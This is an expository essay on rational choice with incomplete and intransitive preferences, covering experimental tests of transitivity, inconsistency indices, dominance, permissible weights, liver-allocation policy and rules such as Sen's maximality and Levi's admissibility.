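*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that Tversky's measure can find a cycle where none exists. In its example, an academic adviser always meets a student at whichever of two places is closer. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the alumni center, the library and the coffee shop changes. Her ranking on any given day is transitive, but over time she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time.

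They therefore tested whether a changing but always transitive ranking could explain each person's choices. Whenever such a ranking places x above y and y above z, it also places x above z. The share of choices for each must then satisfy:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

The adviser just meets this condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A second adviser chooses the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. This adviser breaks the condition, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. By Tversky's measure, the first adviser fails and the second passes.

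Six of Tversky's eight participants broke the condition at least once, but Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation for only one. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles with updated prizes and two new sets. Only one student significantly violated the condition, and did so on both sets of cash gambles. They also criticised requiring participants to choose one gamble every time. Someone with no preference may choose each about half the time, and small random differences can then look like a cycle.

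These results show that changing rankings could explain most of the choices, but not that they do. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a model with changing intransitive preferences might fit the same data.

Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications published between 1977 and 2014, comparing models in which people evaluate differences on each attribute. For two-thirds of the participants about whom the models made predictions, the best-fitting model predicted majority cycles. This result alone does not rule out changing transitive rankings, as the adviser example shows. But they also report that earlier analyses of the replications gave strong evidence against such rankings for about a quarter of participants.

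Some people therefore probably have true cycles when choosing between gambles designed to produce them. The experiments provide much less evidence about ordinary decisions. Someone who finds a cycle in a single round of answers should repeat those comparisons, keeping the criteria fixed and allowing answers other than a strict preference.

### Measuring inconsistency

The number of loops is a poor measure of how inconsistent someone is. Regenwetter and colleagues describe two sets of preferences over 102 options, numbered from 0 to 101. In each set, the higher number is preferred in every pair but one. The exception in one set is a preference for 0 over 2, which creates one loop of three options, while in the other it is a preference for 0 over 101, which creates 100 such loops. Reversing that single preference would remove all the loops in either set.

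Economists often measure the cost of the inconsistency instead. They treat a purchase as evidence that the buyer prefers it to anything else the buyer could have afforded. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example in which a shopper spends $11 on one basket of goods when a second would have cost $8. At different prices, the shopper spends $9 on the second when the first would have cost $7. The shopper seems to prefer each basket to the other, so the two purchases form a cycle.

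The money pump index divides the possible savings in a loop by the total spending. Here the savings are $3 and $2 on spending of $20, so the index is 25%. The shopper could have bought the same baskets for $15 by swapping the two purchases.

The critical cost-efficiency index is the largest fraction that removes all the loops when every budget is reduced to that fraction of its original size. In this example it is 7/9, or 78%, because the shopper could not have afforded the first basket on the second occasion with less than $7. Economists describe the remaining 22% as the share of the budget that the shopper may have wasted through inconsistent choices.

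Kader applied the money pump index to the grocery purchases of 494 households over 26 weeks. He drew each household's purchases as a graph and checked it for cycles. The purchases of 396 households were inconsistent, with an average index of about 6%.

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an earlier experiment in which 154 people each made 50 investment choices. For each choice, participants divided a budget among three assets at new prices, knowing that only one asset would pay out. Twenty people (13%) were fully consistent. By the cost-efficiency measure, the median participant wasted 3.6% of the budget, and a tenth of participants wasted about 13.6% or more.

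All 134 inconsistent people had at least one two-way reversal like the shopper's, in which each of two choices seems preferred to the other. Twenty-five also had longer loops that contained no such reversal. Dembo and colleagues interpret the reversals as failures of completeness and the longer loops as failures of transitivity. They reason that someone with complete preferences who always picks the best affordable option by those preferences would not produce a reversal, even if the preferences were intransitive.

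Incomparability explains reversals well. The shopper chose the first basket over the second plus $3, and later chose the second over the first plus $2. By the small improvement test, the extra money should have decided both choices if the baskets were equal, but it need not decide either if they are incomparable. The shopper still paid $5 more than necessary for the two baskets, which is a loss if the order of the purchases does not matter.

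But a reversal may also come from a mistake or a change of mind, and either could easily happen over fifty rounds. Consistent choices also don't show that someone's preferences are complete. The career chooser could use a weight of 0.5 for every choice and never produce a loop, yet have no view on which weight is right.

### Whether "better than" can form a cycle

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argue that some cycles are not errors, because "better than" is not transitive. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, summarises an argument of this kind that begins with three days of severe torture. A slightly milder pain that lasts much longer seems worse, and an even milder and longer pain seems worse than that. The series continues in this way until it reaches a hangnail that lasts for a very long time, yet the hangnail seems better than the torture.

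For example, suppose pain has 100 levels, and each experience in a series is one level milder than the one before but lasts twice as long. The table compares two possible scores, with higher numbers meaning worse experiences.

| Experience | Pain level | Duration | Level × days | Level × days ÷ (days + 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 days | 300 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 99 | 6 days | 594 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 91 | 4.2 years | 139,776 | 89.3 |
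| 11 | 90 | 8.4 years | 276,480 | 89.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 × 10²⁷ years | 2 × 10³⁰ | 1.0 |

Multiplying level by duration makes each experience worse than the one before, apart from a tie at the last step, but it also makes the hangnail far worse than the torture. The second score gives extra time less and less weight, so it ranks the hangnail as better than the torture. However, it also ranks 8.4 years at level 90 as slightly better than 4.2 years at level 91, which is hard to believe. Any other score would also contradict at least one of the judgments.

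The argument for a cycle depends on all 99 steps and the final comparison being correct. The final comparison involves a length of time that nobody can imagine, so our reaction to it may be unreliable. Baumann also doubts that we can compare the intensity and duration of pain as precisely as the steps require.

In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield (2013) replies to Rachels and Temkin that some of the options may be incomparable. This reply requires giving up some of the steps, but it doesn't require ranking the longer pain as better at those steps, as the second score does. As with X, Y and Z, one unranked step is not enough. If only the step from experience 10 to experience 11 were unranked, 11 would still be better than 12, and so on down to the hangnail. The hangnail is better than the torture, which is better than 2, and so on down to 10. By transitivity,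 11 would be better than 10, so that step would be ranked after all. At least two steps must therefore be unranked if the hangnail is better than the torture.

Handfield adds that people can reasonably keep what they have when the alternative is incomparable with it. Someone who starts with the hangnail and is offered slightly worse but much shorter pains would then stop at the first unranked step instead of trading all the way to the torture. This view keeps "better than" transitive and still explains why most of the steps seem right. However, it requires some steps to be unranked even though each, taken alone, seems as clear as the others.

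### Baumann's defence of cyclic preferences

Baumann argues that preferences can rationally form a cycle without a long series of options or any claim about which option is better. In his example, Fred is choosing between pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 and saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. An extra $2 hardly matters to Fred, so he prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti. But an extra $4 matters a lot, so he prefers pizza to saltimbocca.

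Baumann illustrates such a cycle by assigning numbers to the differences between meals. Each step up in quality adds 0.3 for taste and subtracts 0.001 for the extra $2, a net gain of 0.299. Going from saltimbocca back to pizza subtracts 0.6 for taste and adds 0.799 for the $4 saved, a net gain of 0.199. Every move around the loop is an improvement for Fred. Baumann thinks such a cycle can be rational only when at least two criteria matter and differences on at least one of them do not count in proportion to their size. On this view, someone who judged three fruits by taste alone and had cyclic preferences would be irrational.

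Baumann rejects the objection that Fred should decide how good each meal is for its price and then compare the results, because he thinks an option has value only in comparison with others. The usual reply to the money pump argument is that Fred could foresee the trades and refuse them. Baumann also objects that the argument wrongly assumes Fred could have avoided his cyclic preferences. He adds that similar money pumps exist for intransitive indifference, which many people accept.

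The disagreement is partly about whether small differences must add up. Fred treats the $4 difference between pizza and saltimbocca as important, but treats it as almost nothing when it is split into two steps. Baumann thinks this is an ordinary feature of how people value money, while someone who thinks the $4 matters equally either way will think Fred is making a mistake.

Even if Fred is rational, his preferences do not determine what he should order when all three meals are available, because for each meal there is another he prefers. Baumann accepts this and holds that people can compare options only in pairs. Scoring the meals would rank them, but the ranking would contradict at least one of Fred's preferences, and nothing in those preferences determines which one.

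## Removing dominated options and drawing up a partial ranking

Once the comparisons are free of cycles, the chooser can begin to shorten the list of options. An option is dominated if some other option matches it on every attribute and beats it on at least one. Striking out dominated options requires no view on how much one attribute matters against another, so it comes before any use of weights:

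1. List every attribute that matters to the choice.
2. Rate each option on each attribute.
3. Strike out every option that another one dominates, and write down which one.
4. Among the rest, strike out any option that scores lower than some other option at every permissible weight.
5. Record each pair that is still undecided as unranked.

In the career example, Music beats Part-time music on both pay and fulfilment, and Better-paid law matches Law on fulfilment and pays more. The chooser therefore strikes out Part-time music and Law. Better-paid law, Music and Teaching remain, because in any pair of these, one pays more and the other is more fulfilling.

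The chooser loses nothing by removing dominated options. Music dominates Part-time music, so any new career that dominated Music would dominate Part-time music too. For the same reason, every option removed from a finite list is worse than at least one that stays. But if the firm withdraws the raise, Better-paid law is no longer on offer and Law returns to the list, since neither Music nor Teaching dominates it. A chooser who wrote down the reason for each removal will notice that Law should return.

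### What dominance leaves undecided

The result depends on the list of attributes. Part-time music is dominated only because the list leaves out free time. If the chooser adds free time and rates Music at 3 and Part-time music at 8, neither career dominates the other. A new attribute can undo dominance, but it can create dominance only between options that had identical ratings on everything else.

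Dominance becomes rarer as the list of attributes grows. If ratings were independent and never tied, the chance that one of two options dominated the other would be 1 in 2 with two attributes, 1 in 16 with five and 1 in 512 with ten. Real ratings are rarely independent. Dominance is more common when options that rate well on one attribute tend to rate well on the others, and less common when a gain on one attribute usually means a loss on another.

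Dominance also does not depend on the size of a difference. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Anyone can rank these two, but neither dominates the other if cake counts as an attribute. Similarly, a legal career rated 8.4 for pay and 10 for fulfilment would not dominate Better-paid law, which is rated 8.5 for pay and 3 for fulfilment.

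The absence of dominance also does not show whether two options are equal or incomparable. Wang compares a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges with one of 1 apple and 7 oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other, so whether they are equal or incomparable for a shopper depends on the exchange rates the shopper accepts. Suppose that one shopper always counts an apple as worth 1.5 oranges. Both bundles are then worth 8.5 oranges, and the shopper is indifferent. Another shopper accepts any rate from 1 to 2 oranges per apple. The first bundle is worth less than the second at a rate of 1 (7 against 8) and more at a rate of 2 (10 against 9), so this shopper cannot rank them. Adding half an orange to the first bundle would make the first shopper prefer it, but the second shopper still could not rank the two.

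### Ranking further pairs with weights

The permissible weights can rank some of the pairs that dominance leaves undecided, though they rank no further pairs among the original five careers. In any pair drawn from Better-paid law, Music and Teaching, for example, each career scores higher than the other at some pay weight between 0.4 and 0.7. But suppose the chooser also considers Banking, with a pay rating of 9 and a fulfilment rating of 1. No other career pays as much, so none dominates it. However, Better-paid law scores higher than Banking across the permissible range, by 5.2 to 4.2 when pay has a weight of 0.4 and by 6.85 to 6.6 when it has a weight of 0.7. Banking offers half a point more pay for two points less fulfilment, which is worthwhile only if pay has a weight above 0.8, so the chooser strikes it out.

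With three or more attributes, the permissible weights form a region instead of a line with two ends to check. If the region has straight edges, the chooser needs to check each of its corners.

Dominance is itself the result of accepting every weight strictly between 0 and 1. Narrowing the range can add rankings but never removes one, since a career that scores higher across a wide range also does so across any part of it. The six careers form 15 pairs:

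| Weights on pay that the chooser accepts | Pairs ranked | Careers that no other career beats |
|---|---|---|
| All between 0 and 1 | 2 | Better-paid law, Music, Teaching, Banking |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 3 | Better-paid law, Music, Teaching |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 13 | Better-paid law |
| 0.65 only | 15 | Better-paid law |

The result depends mostly on narrowing the range of weights from 0.4–0.7 to 0.6–0.7, so a chooser who narrows it merely to get an answer has in effect picked the answer. Teaching doesn't have the highest score at any weight, but no single career beats it at every permissible weight, so it stays on the list for now.

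### Completing a partial ranking

The chooser now has a partial ranking, which is transitive but leaves some pairs open. A completion keeps all of its preferences and fills in the rest. If Better-paid law ranks above Law and Music is unranked with both, there are three completions without ties, and each of them matches some of the permissible weights:

| Weight on pay | Completion, best career first |
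|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.526 | Music, Better-paid law, Law |
| 0.526 to 0.556 | Better-paid law, Music, Law |
| 0.556 to 0.7 | Better-paid law, Law, Music |

Allowing ties adds two more completions, one in which Music ties with Better-paid law and one in which it ties with Law. These ties occur exactly at the weights where the order changes. The only preference shared by all the completions is for Better-paid law over Law, so keeping only what they share recovers the partial ranking.

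Giving each option a single score amounts to picking one of the complete rankings consistent with the partial ranking. The scores cannot produce a cycle, but the chooser's preferences give no reason to pick that complete ranking over the others.

Filling the gaps one pair at a time is riskier. Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *How vague can one be?*, describe someone who ranks options by fairness and turns to efficiency only when fairness gives no answer. Each criterion is transitive, but the combination may not be. Suppose the career chooser settles unranked pairs by the shorter commute, and Law has the shortest commute, followed by Music and then Better-paid law. The chooser would then prefer Law to Music and Music to Better-paid law, but still prefer Better-paid law to Law. The chooser can avoid this cycle by building the ranking from the top, each time picking the career with the shortest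 commute among those that no remaining career beats in the partial ranking. This puts Music first, then Better-paid law, then Law.

The number of complete rankings consistent with a partial ranking grows quickly as options are added. The six careers have 120 such rankings without ties, but only 11 of them match a permissible weight. Teaching comes first in 20 of the 120, although no permissible weight puts it first. Someone who kept the partial ranking but discarded the weights could not tell the 11 from the other 109.

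### Sets of utility functions

The range of weights is one example of the sets of utility functions that economists use in place of a single score. Each permissible weight gives one function, and one option is at least as good as another only if its score is at least as high under every function.

The set may describe a chooser's considered view, or only what someone else knows about it. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) illustrates the second case with options rated on three attributes. Suppose an adviser knows only that a client prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0), and assumes that an attribute doesn't affect the comparison between two options with the same rating on it. The adviser can conclude that the client prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), because every ranking that fits the evidence includes that preference. The adviser cannot tell how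 the client compares (1, 1, 1) with (0, 2, 2). Another question might settle that, but further questions will not settle how Law compares with Music if the chooser really accepts the whole range of weights.

Two theorems show when utility functions can represent incomplete preferences over lotteries, which are options that give each prize with a known probability. Robert Aumann proved one in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the other in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004). Both theorems assume that "at least as good as" is transitive and that preferences satisfy independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change how they compare.

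Aumann adds a weak continuity condition and proves that, for a finite number of prizes, there is a utility function whose average value is higher for the preferred lottery in every ranked pair and equal for ties. This is a Richter-Peleg score for lotteries, so one lottery can have a higher value than another without the person preferring it.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok assume a stronger form of continuity. If one lottery remains at least as good as another while both change gradually, it must still be at least as good at the end point. They prove that there is then a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another if and only if its average utility is at least as high on every function in the set. More than one set can represent the same preferences. For example, the weights 0.4 and 0.7 alone rank the careers just as the whole range between them does.

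Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, extends this approach to choices whose results depend on quantum measurements, and points out that a condition can hold for the overall preferences without holding for each function in the set. A person might compare two results the same way whichever event leads to them, even though some of the functions compare them differently from one event to another. Those differences can cancel out when the functions are combined, so Duarte has to impose the condition on the functions directly.

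Manzini and Mariotti keep a single utility function, u, and add a second function that gives the vagueness of each pair of options. A person prefers x to y when u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than the vagueness of that pair. For a finite list, the vagueness can be 0 for every ranked pair and 1 for every unranked one. The six careers fit this model with the weighted sum at 0.5 as u, because no two of their scores differ by more than 1. But the vagueness function is then just a list of 15 entries showing which pairs are unranked, and unlike the set of weights, it doesn't explain why.

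A set of utility functions cannot produce a cycle, whatever the scale of the ratings, but some other methods that leave pairs unranked do not guarantee a transitive result. Cailloux and Destercke describe one that prefers the option with the higher rating on most attributes, unless it falls too far behind on any one attribute. With a limit of 2 points, this veto blocks all three preferences in the earlier cycle of X, Y and Z. If every rating in that example were half as large, no gap would reach the limit and the cycle would return.

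### Permissible rankings

Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Degrees of Commensurability and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2022), interpret the set as the rankings a person may reasonably hold. One option is better than another if every permissible ranking places it higher, and the two are equally good if every permissible ranking ties them. If some permissible rankings favour Law and others favour Music, two people can disagree about which career is better without either being mistaken. On this reading, someone who adopts a single score may be expressing a reasonable preference, but would be wrong to insist that everyone share it.

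They also allow for degrees. An option may be close to better than another if it comes out ahead in nearly all permissible rankings. Law beats Banking at weights from 0.4 up to 0.667, which is 89% of the range, while Music beats Law over only 52% of it. Calling both pairs "unranked" hides this difference. But the percentages depend on how we measure the range. If we express the same weights as the value of a point of pay in points of fulfilment, they run from 0.67 to 2.33, and Law beats Banking over 80% of that range. The chooser would need a reason to prefer one measure before relying much on the exact figure.

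### Allocating donated livers

A study of liver transplants in the United States applied dominance to rules instead of careers. When a donated liver becomes available, sharing it across a wide area helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but it also means longer journeys, and a liver is often unusable 10 to 12 hours after surgeons remove it. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, compared seven schemes, each with settings that policymakers could adjust:

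| Scheme | Who gets priority | Adjustable settings |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized districts | Patients in the donor's district, under the existing rules | Number and make-up of districts |
| Acuity circles | Patients in narrow bands of sickness, within three circles around the donor hospital | Radii and a sickness threshold |
| Broader two-circle | As above, with wider bands for urgent patients | Radii and a sickness threshold |
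| Concentric circles | Patients in the nearer circle, then by sickness | Two radii |
| Population circles | As above, with circles sized by the number of patients waiting | Two population thresholds |
| Continuous scoring | Patients with the highest sickness score after a penalty for distance | Size of the penalty |
| Binned continuous scoring | As above, with distance rounded to the nearest 50 nautical miles | Size of the penalty |

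MELD, the usual sickness score, runs from 6 to 40 and reflects the risk of death within three months. Suppose one patient scores 35 and is 500 nautical miles from the donor, and another scores 28 and is 100 miles away. With a penalty of 0.01 per mile, the distant patient leads 30 to 27. With a penalty of 0.02, the nearer patient leads 26 to 25. The penalty has the same role as the weight on pay. As Wang observes, once someone fixes the settings, a rule automatically determines the result in every case, and the hard choice is between rules.

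Wang reports that the team simulated hundreds of configurations, using patient and donor records from 2010 and 2011 and averaging 20 runs for each configuration. They recorded deaths, transplants, travel distance and time, the share of livers flown, and how much patients' sickness at transplant varied between areas. They also tried replacing MELD with OPOM, a machine-learning prediction of whether a patient would die or become too ill for a transplant. Under the existing district policy, this change reduced simulated deaths by an average of 418 a year.

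The team then plotted the results as trade-off curves, which set average travel distance against either deaths or the variation in sickness between areas (Akshat, Ma and Raghavan, *Improving Broader Sharing to Address Geographic Inequity in Liver Transplantation*). On the graph of deaths, a configuration is dominated if another has fewer deaths for the same travel or less. That configuration might still be among the best on the graph of variation, so ruling it out requires checking all the outcomes together.

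Kasiske, Pyke and Snyder (2020) report in *Continuous distribution as an organ allocation framework* that continuous scoring with OPOM had the lowest overall mortality. No rule with more deaths can dominate it, however far livers travel under OPOM. But they doubt whether doctors and patients would accept a "black box". This adds another attribute, whether patients can check the formula, which none of the curves show. A rule that patients can check would then also be undominated, even with slightly more deaths.

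Policymakers using the curves still had to decide how much extra travel was worthwhile for fewer deaths or more equal access. The board of the national transplant network voted in December 2018 to replace the old districts with circles, and the resulting Acuity Circles policy took effect in February 2020. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* (2022) later compared that policy with a weighted score. The score led to fewer deaths (7,679 against 7,771) and shorter average journeys (264 nautical miles against 273), so it dominated Acuity Circles on those two outcomes. However, livers travelled farther to the sickest patients under the score. Anyone who counts that as a separate disadvantage has to leave the two policies unranked or assign weights to the outcomes.

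These comparisons depend on the accuracy of the simulations. Dominance depends only on which policy does better on each outcome, not on how much better it does. That should limit the effect of simulation errors, because Kasiske and colleagues trust the standard simulator to predict the direction of a change but not its size. Yet their figures include a case where it got the direction wrong. Before a 2013 policy called Share 35, the simulator predicted that the death rate among the most urgent adult patients would rise from 458 to 502 per 100 years of waiting. The observed rate fell from 542 to 396. There are very few such patients at any time, so chance may explain some of the mismatch, but a gap of about 1% in predicted deaths is still a weak reason to discard a policy.

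In the simulator, patients also accept offers at the same rate under every policy. Akshat and colleagues built a model in which patients become choosier when they expect more offers. It predicted that Acuity Circles would be about as equal between areas as Share 35, but would lead to more refused livers and less benefit from transplants. A third policy, which varied the size of the circle around each donor hospital to even out the ratio of livers to waiting patients across the country, did better than both on efficiency and improved equality between areas. If that model is right, the policy in force was dominated on the outcomes they measured, and policymakers could have improved it without deciding how to trade equality against efficiency.

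## Choosing among the options that remain

After the chooser rules out Law, Part-time music and Banking, three careers remain: Better-paid law, Music and Teaching. None of the three is best, meaning at least as good as every other option, because the chooser cannot rank any two of them. But all three are maximal, meaning that the chooser prefers no available career to any of them.

A finite list always has a maximal option if the chooser's strict preferences contain no cycle. A chooser who starts with any option and keeps moving to one they prefer will never return to an earlier option, so they must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a maximal option. For every menu to have a best option, the preferences must also be complete.

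### Sen's case for maximal options

The economist Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging their options. He argues that it is enough for rationality to take a maximal option, meaning one that is not worse than any other available option. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey that cannot decide between two haystacks starves. If the donkey had to take the best option, it could not take either haystack, because it has not judged either to be at least as good as the other. Under Sen's rule, it may take either haystack but may not starve, because starving is worse than both.

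Jitendranath, in *Optimization and Beyond* (2024), objects that Sen's rule makes hard choices disappear. In Sophie's Choice, a Nazi guard tells a mother that only one of her two children will live and that she must decide which. Both options are maximal, so the rule implies that she has a rationally justified choice. Jitendranath finds this unacceptable and defines a hard choice as one in which no option is rationally justified.

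Jitendranath also gives a formal argument. Suppose a doctor has diagnosed tuberculosis, and a nurse asks about COVID-19. If the doctor can decide between those two diagnoses, adding COVID-19 to the original list should not create a hard choice. But every pair of options contains a maximal one, so under Sen's rule no pair is hard. Adding options one at a time then shows that longer lists are not hard either. Anyone who believes that hard choices exist must therefore reject Sen's rule or the principle about adding options.

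The objection depends on that definition of a hard choice. A defender of Sen can say that Sophie's choice is hard because she loses a child either way and has no reason to save one over the other. Sen's rule still excludes refusing to answer if both children would die as a result.

Sen also suggests treating all the maximal options on a menu as if they were equally good. This works for a single choice, but the chooser should not reuse the ties as scores on other menus, because no score fits all the careers.

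Under Sen's rule, the firm's raise makes Law impermissible but leaves Music permissible, which could not happen if the two had equal scores. In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, Seamus Bradley argues that permissible options should have to remain permissible or become impermissible together only when someone judges them on a single scale. He compares other choice rules to a vegetarian's, which rejects every dish containing meat without implying that the remaining dishes are equally good.

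### Levi's stricter rule

In a 1986 book also called *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Isaac Levi agrees that a rational act need not be optimal, but requires it to be "admissible". On his account, a person has several permissible ways of scoring the options, and any weighted average of these is permissible too. An option is admissible if it scores highest on at least one permissible scoring. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006), he calls it "extremely unrealistic" to assume that people assign exact utilities, but thinks sets of permissible utility functions are realistic.

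Levi's rule excludes Teaching, which does not come first at any permissible weight.

| Rule | When it permits an option | Careers permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The option is at least as good as every other | None |
| Maximality | The chooser prefers no other option to it | Better-paid law, Music, Teaching |
| Levi's admissibility | It scores highest at some permissible weight | Better-paid law, Music |
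| A single score | It scores highest at a weight of 0.5 | Music |

Teaching could be admissible without coming first at either end of the range. If its fulfilment rating rose from 5 to 5.9, it would still trail Music at a weight of 0.4 and Better-paid law at 0.7. But at 0.53 it would score highest, with 5.95 against 5.92 for Better-paid law and 5.88 for Music, so Levi's rule would permit it.

One argument for excluding Teaching is that a coin toss between the other two careers does better. At a weight of 0.4, the toss averages 5.8 and Teaching scores 5.4. At a weight of 0.7, the toss averages about 6.0 and Teaching scores 5.7, and the toss is also ahead at every weight in between. Seamus Bradley sees no reason why someone choosing from a list should reject an option because it loses to a mixture that is not on the list. The chooser also ends up with one career, not an average of two.

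Levi's rule has the odd consequence that an option can be admissible against each of two others alone but not when all three are available. Teaching is admissible against Music alone because it scores higher at a weight of 0.7, and against Better-paid law alone because it scores higher at 0.4, but it is not admissible against both together. Seamus Bradley holds that an option permissible on each of two menus should remain permissible on the combined menu, and he prefers maximality to Levi's rule. His paper concerns Levi's version for uncertain outcomes. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* defines that version as requiring an option to have the highest expected utility for some permissible pair of probabilities and utilities.

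A cautious chooser who expects to learn later which weight was right might also have a practical reason to keep Teaching. Its score is at least 5.4 at every permissible weight, whereas each of the other two careers can fall to 5.2. Levi's rule is more persuasive if the weights are rival views of what matters and the chooser wants an option that at least one view ranks first.

### Options that tie with a worse one

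Maximality can also permit an option that ties with something clearly inferior. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, describes a teacher who has only a range of marks for each student:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

When two students' ranges overlap in a subject, the teacher treats neither as clearly better. Ann ranks above Bob because she is clearly better at maths and not clearly worse at English. Bob and Carol tie because each is clearly better at one subject. The teacher leaves Ann and Carol unranked because their ranges overlap in both subjects.

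The teacher must choose one student for a prize, and both Ann and Carol are maximal. Richard Bradley proposes "strong maximality", which also excludes any option that ties with an excluded one. Under this rule, the teacher first removes Bob because Ann beats him, then Carol because she ties with Bob, and gives the prize to Ann. On a finite list, this procedure always leaves at least one option if the preferences meet Suzumura's condition on circular chains.

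Strong maximality and plain maximality give the same result whenever "at least as good as" is transitive, as it is for the careers. Teaching stays on the list under both rules because no other career ties with it at every permissible weight. In the prize example, Carol is ruled out only if she and Bob count as tied. Each is better at one subject, which could equally be a reason to leave them unranked, and Carol would then remain eligible. Mistaking an unranked pair for a tie can therefore remove an option that the chooser had no reason to reject.

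### Picking, waiting and committing

If several options are still permissible, the chooser can simply pick one, which means taking it without a reason to prefer it to the others. A shopper does this with identical tins of soup, and a coin toss is one way to do it. The person choosing between music and law has reasons for each career, but these reasons do not favour either one overall.

Preferences can explain why someone did not take Law when Better-paid law was available, but not why they took Music instead of Better-paid law. As Richard Bradley notes, the explanation may lie in how the options were presented or in which one caught the person's attention. Mistaking a pick for a preference can distort group decisions. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) gives the example of a community deciding between planting trees and building a playground. The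 community may decide less efficiently if it records residents as preferring one option when they find the two equally good.

Some people are happy to leave such choices to chance. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Cettolin and Riedl in which participants could choose a bet with known odds, choose one with unknown odds, or let a random device decide. Half used the device more than once. In a follow-up, about half of these repeat users were never willing to pay a small amount for it, as one would expect if they merely could not rank the bets. About a third were always willing to pay, which suggests that they liked randomising for its own sake.

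Picking is mostly harmless when the options are maximal, the person who picks bears the consequences, and the choice will not combine with later ones to produce a loss. Picking is easier to object to when someone else bears the consequences. A patient who would have received a liver under one of two unranked policies can reasonably ask why the board adopted the other, and "we had to pick one" is a poor answer. A lottery would at least give similar patients the same chance, whereas a score with arbitrarily chosen weights favours the same kind of patient every time. Sen adds that people may care how a choice is made and who makes it. Someone might happily toss a coin to make a decision about their own career but resent an employer who did it for them.

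Gathering information helps only if a lack of information is the problem. Sen calls incompleteness "tentative" when it comes from limited information and "assertive" when it comes from an unresolved conflict of values.

Chang thinks a person can also choose between two options that are on a par by committing to one of them, which gives them a new reason to choose it. Someone who commits to music in effect limits the weight on pay to values below 0.526, where Music comes first, without claiming that higher weights were mistaken. One objection is that the chooser had no more reason to commit to music than to law, so the commitment is itself arbitrary. For Chang, making such a commitment is part of how people decide who they will be. Unlike a coin toss, it also leaves the chooser preferring music, so they do not need to keep reopening the question.

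Finally, the chooser can wait. *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (Gerasimou, 2016) repeats a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and left with neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop. People may also defer because no option is good enough or because there are too many.

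In Gerasimou's model of indecision, a person chooses only when some option is at least as good as every other on the menu, and otherwise defers. Someone who regards two options as equal is willing to take either whenever they are willing to take one, whereas someone who cannot compare them takes neither while both are available. An observer can therefore tell ties from unranked pairs without improving one of the options. The person's choices are always consistent, but the career chooser would keep waiting even if having no career were worse than any of the three careers.

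### An experiment on forced and optional choice

Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested whether people choose more consistently when they are free to defer. They ran two experiments at the University of St Andrews, in 2013–14 and 2018, using five headsets with similar prices but different features. The wireless headset, for instance, came from a less familiar brand. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now".

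At the end, the researchers drew one menu at random for each person and had them make a final choice from it. One participant in four won the headset they chose. In the first experiment, winners started with £7 and lost £4 if they switched from one headset to another, or £1 if they had deferred. In the second, they started with £8 and lost £6 for switching or 50p for having deferred. Only participants in the first experiment could try the headsets before the final choice.

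The researchers excluded 29 of the 374 participants because they failed a quiz on the instructions, five because their choices looked random, and 58 because they had deferred even when only one headset was available. This left 128 people in the forced group and 154 in the optional group. They report that their main results hold, with stronger statistical significance, if they include the 63 people excluded for the last two reasons.

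Besides counting reversals like the grocery shopper's, they used two indices of inconsistency. The Houtman–Maks index is the smallest number of choices that must be discarded for the rest to fit a single ranking. The Swaps index counts the better options a person passed over, according to the ranking that makes this count smallest. Suppose someone choosing from pairs ranks z above x and x above y, but takes y when all three are available. Their Houtman–Maks index is 1, because discarding that last choice makes the rest consistent, and their Swaps index is 2, because they passed over both z and x.

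| Measure, both experiments combined | Forced choice | Optional choice | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with no reversals or longer cycles | 57% | 71% | 0.018 |
| Average number of reversals | 3.63 | 2.65 | 0.020 |
| Average Houtman–Maks index | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.032 |
| Average Swaps index | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.035 |

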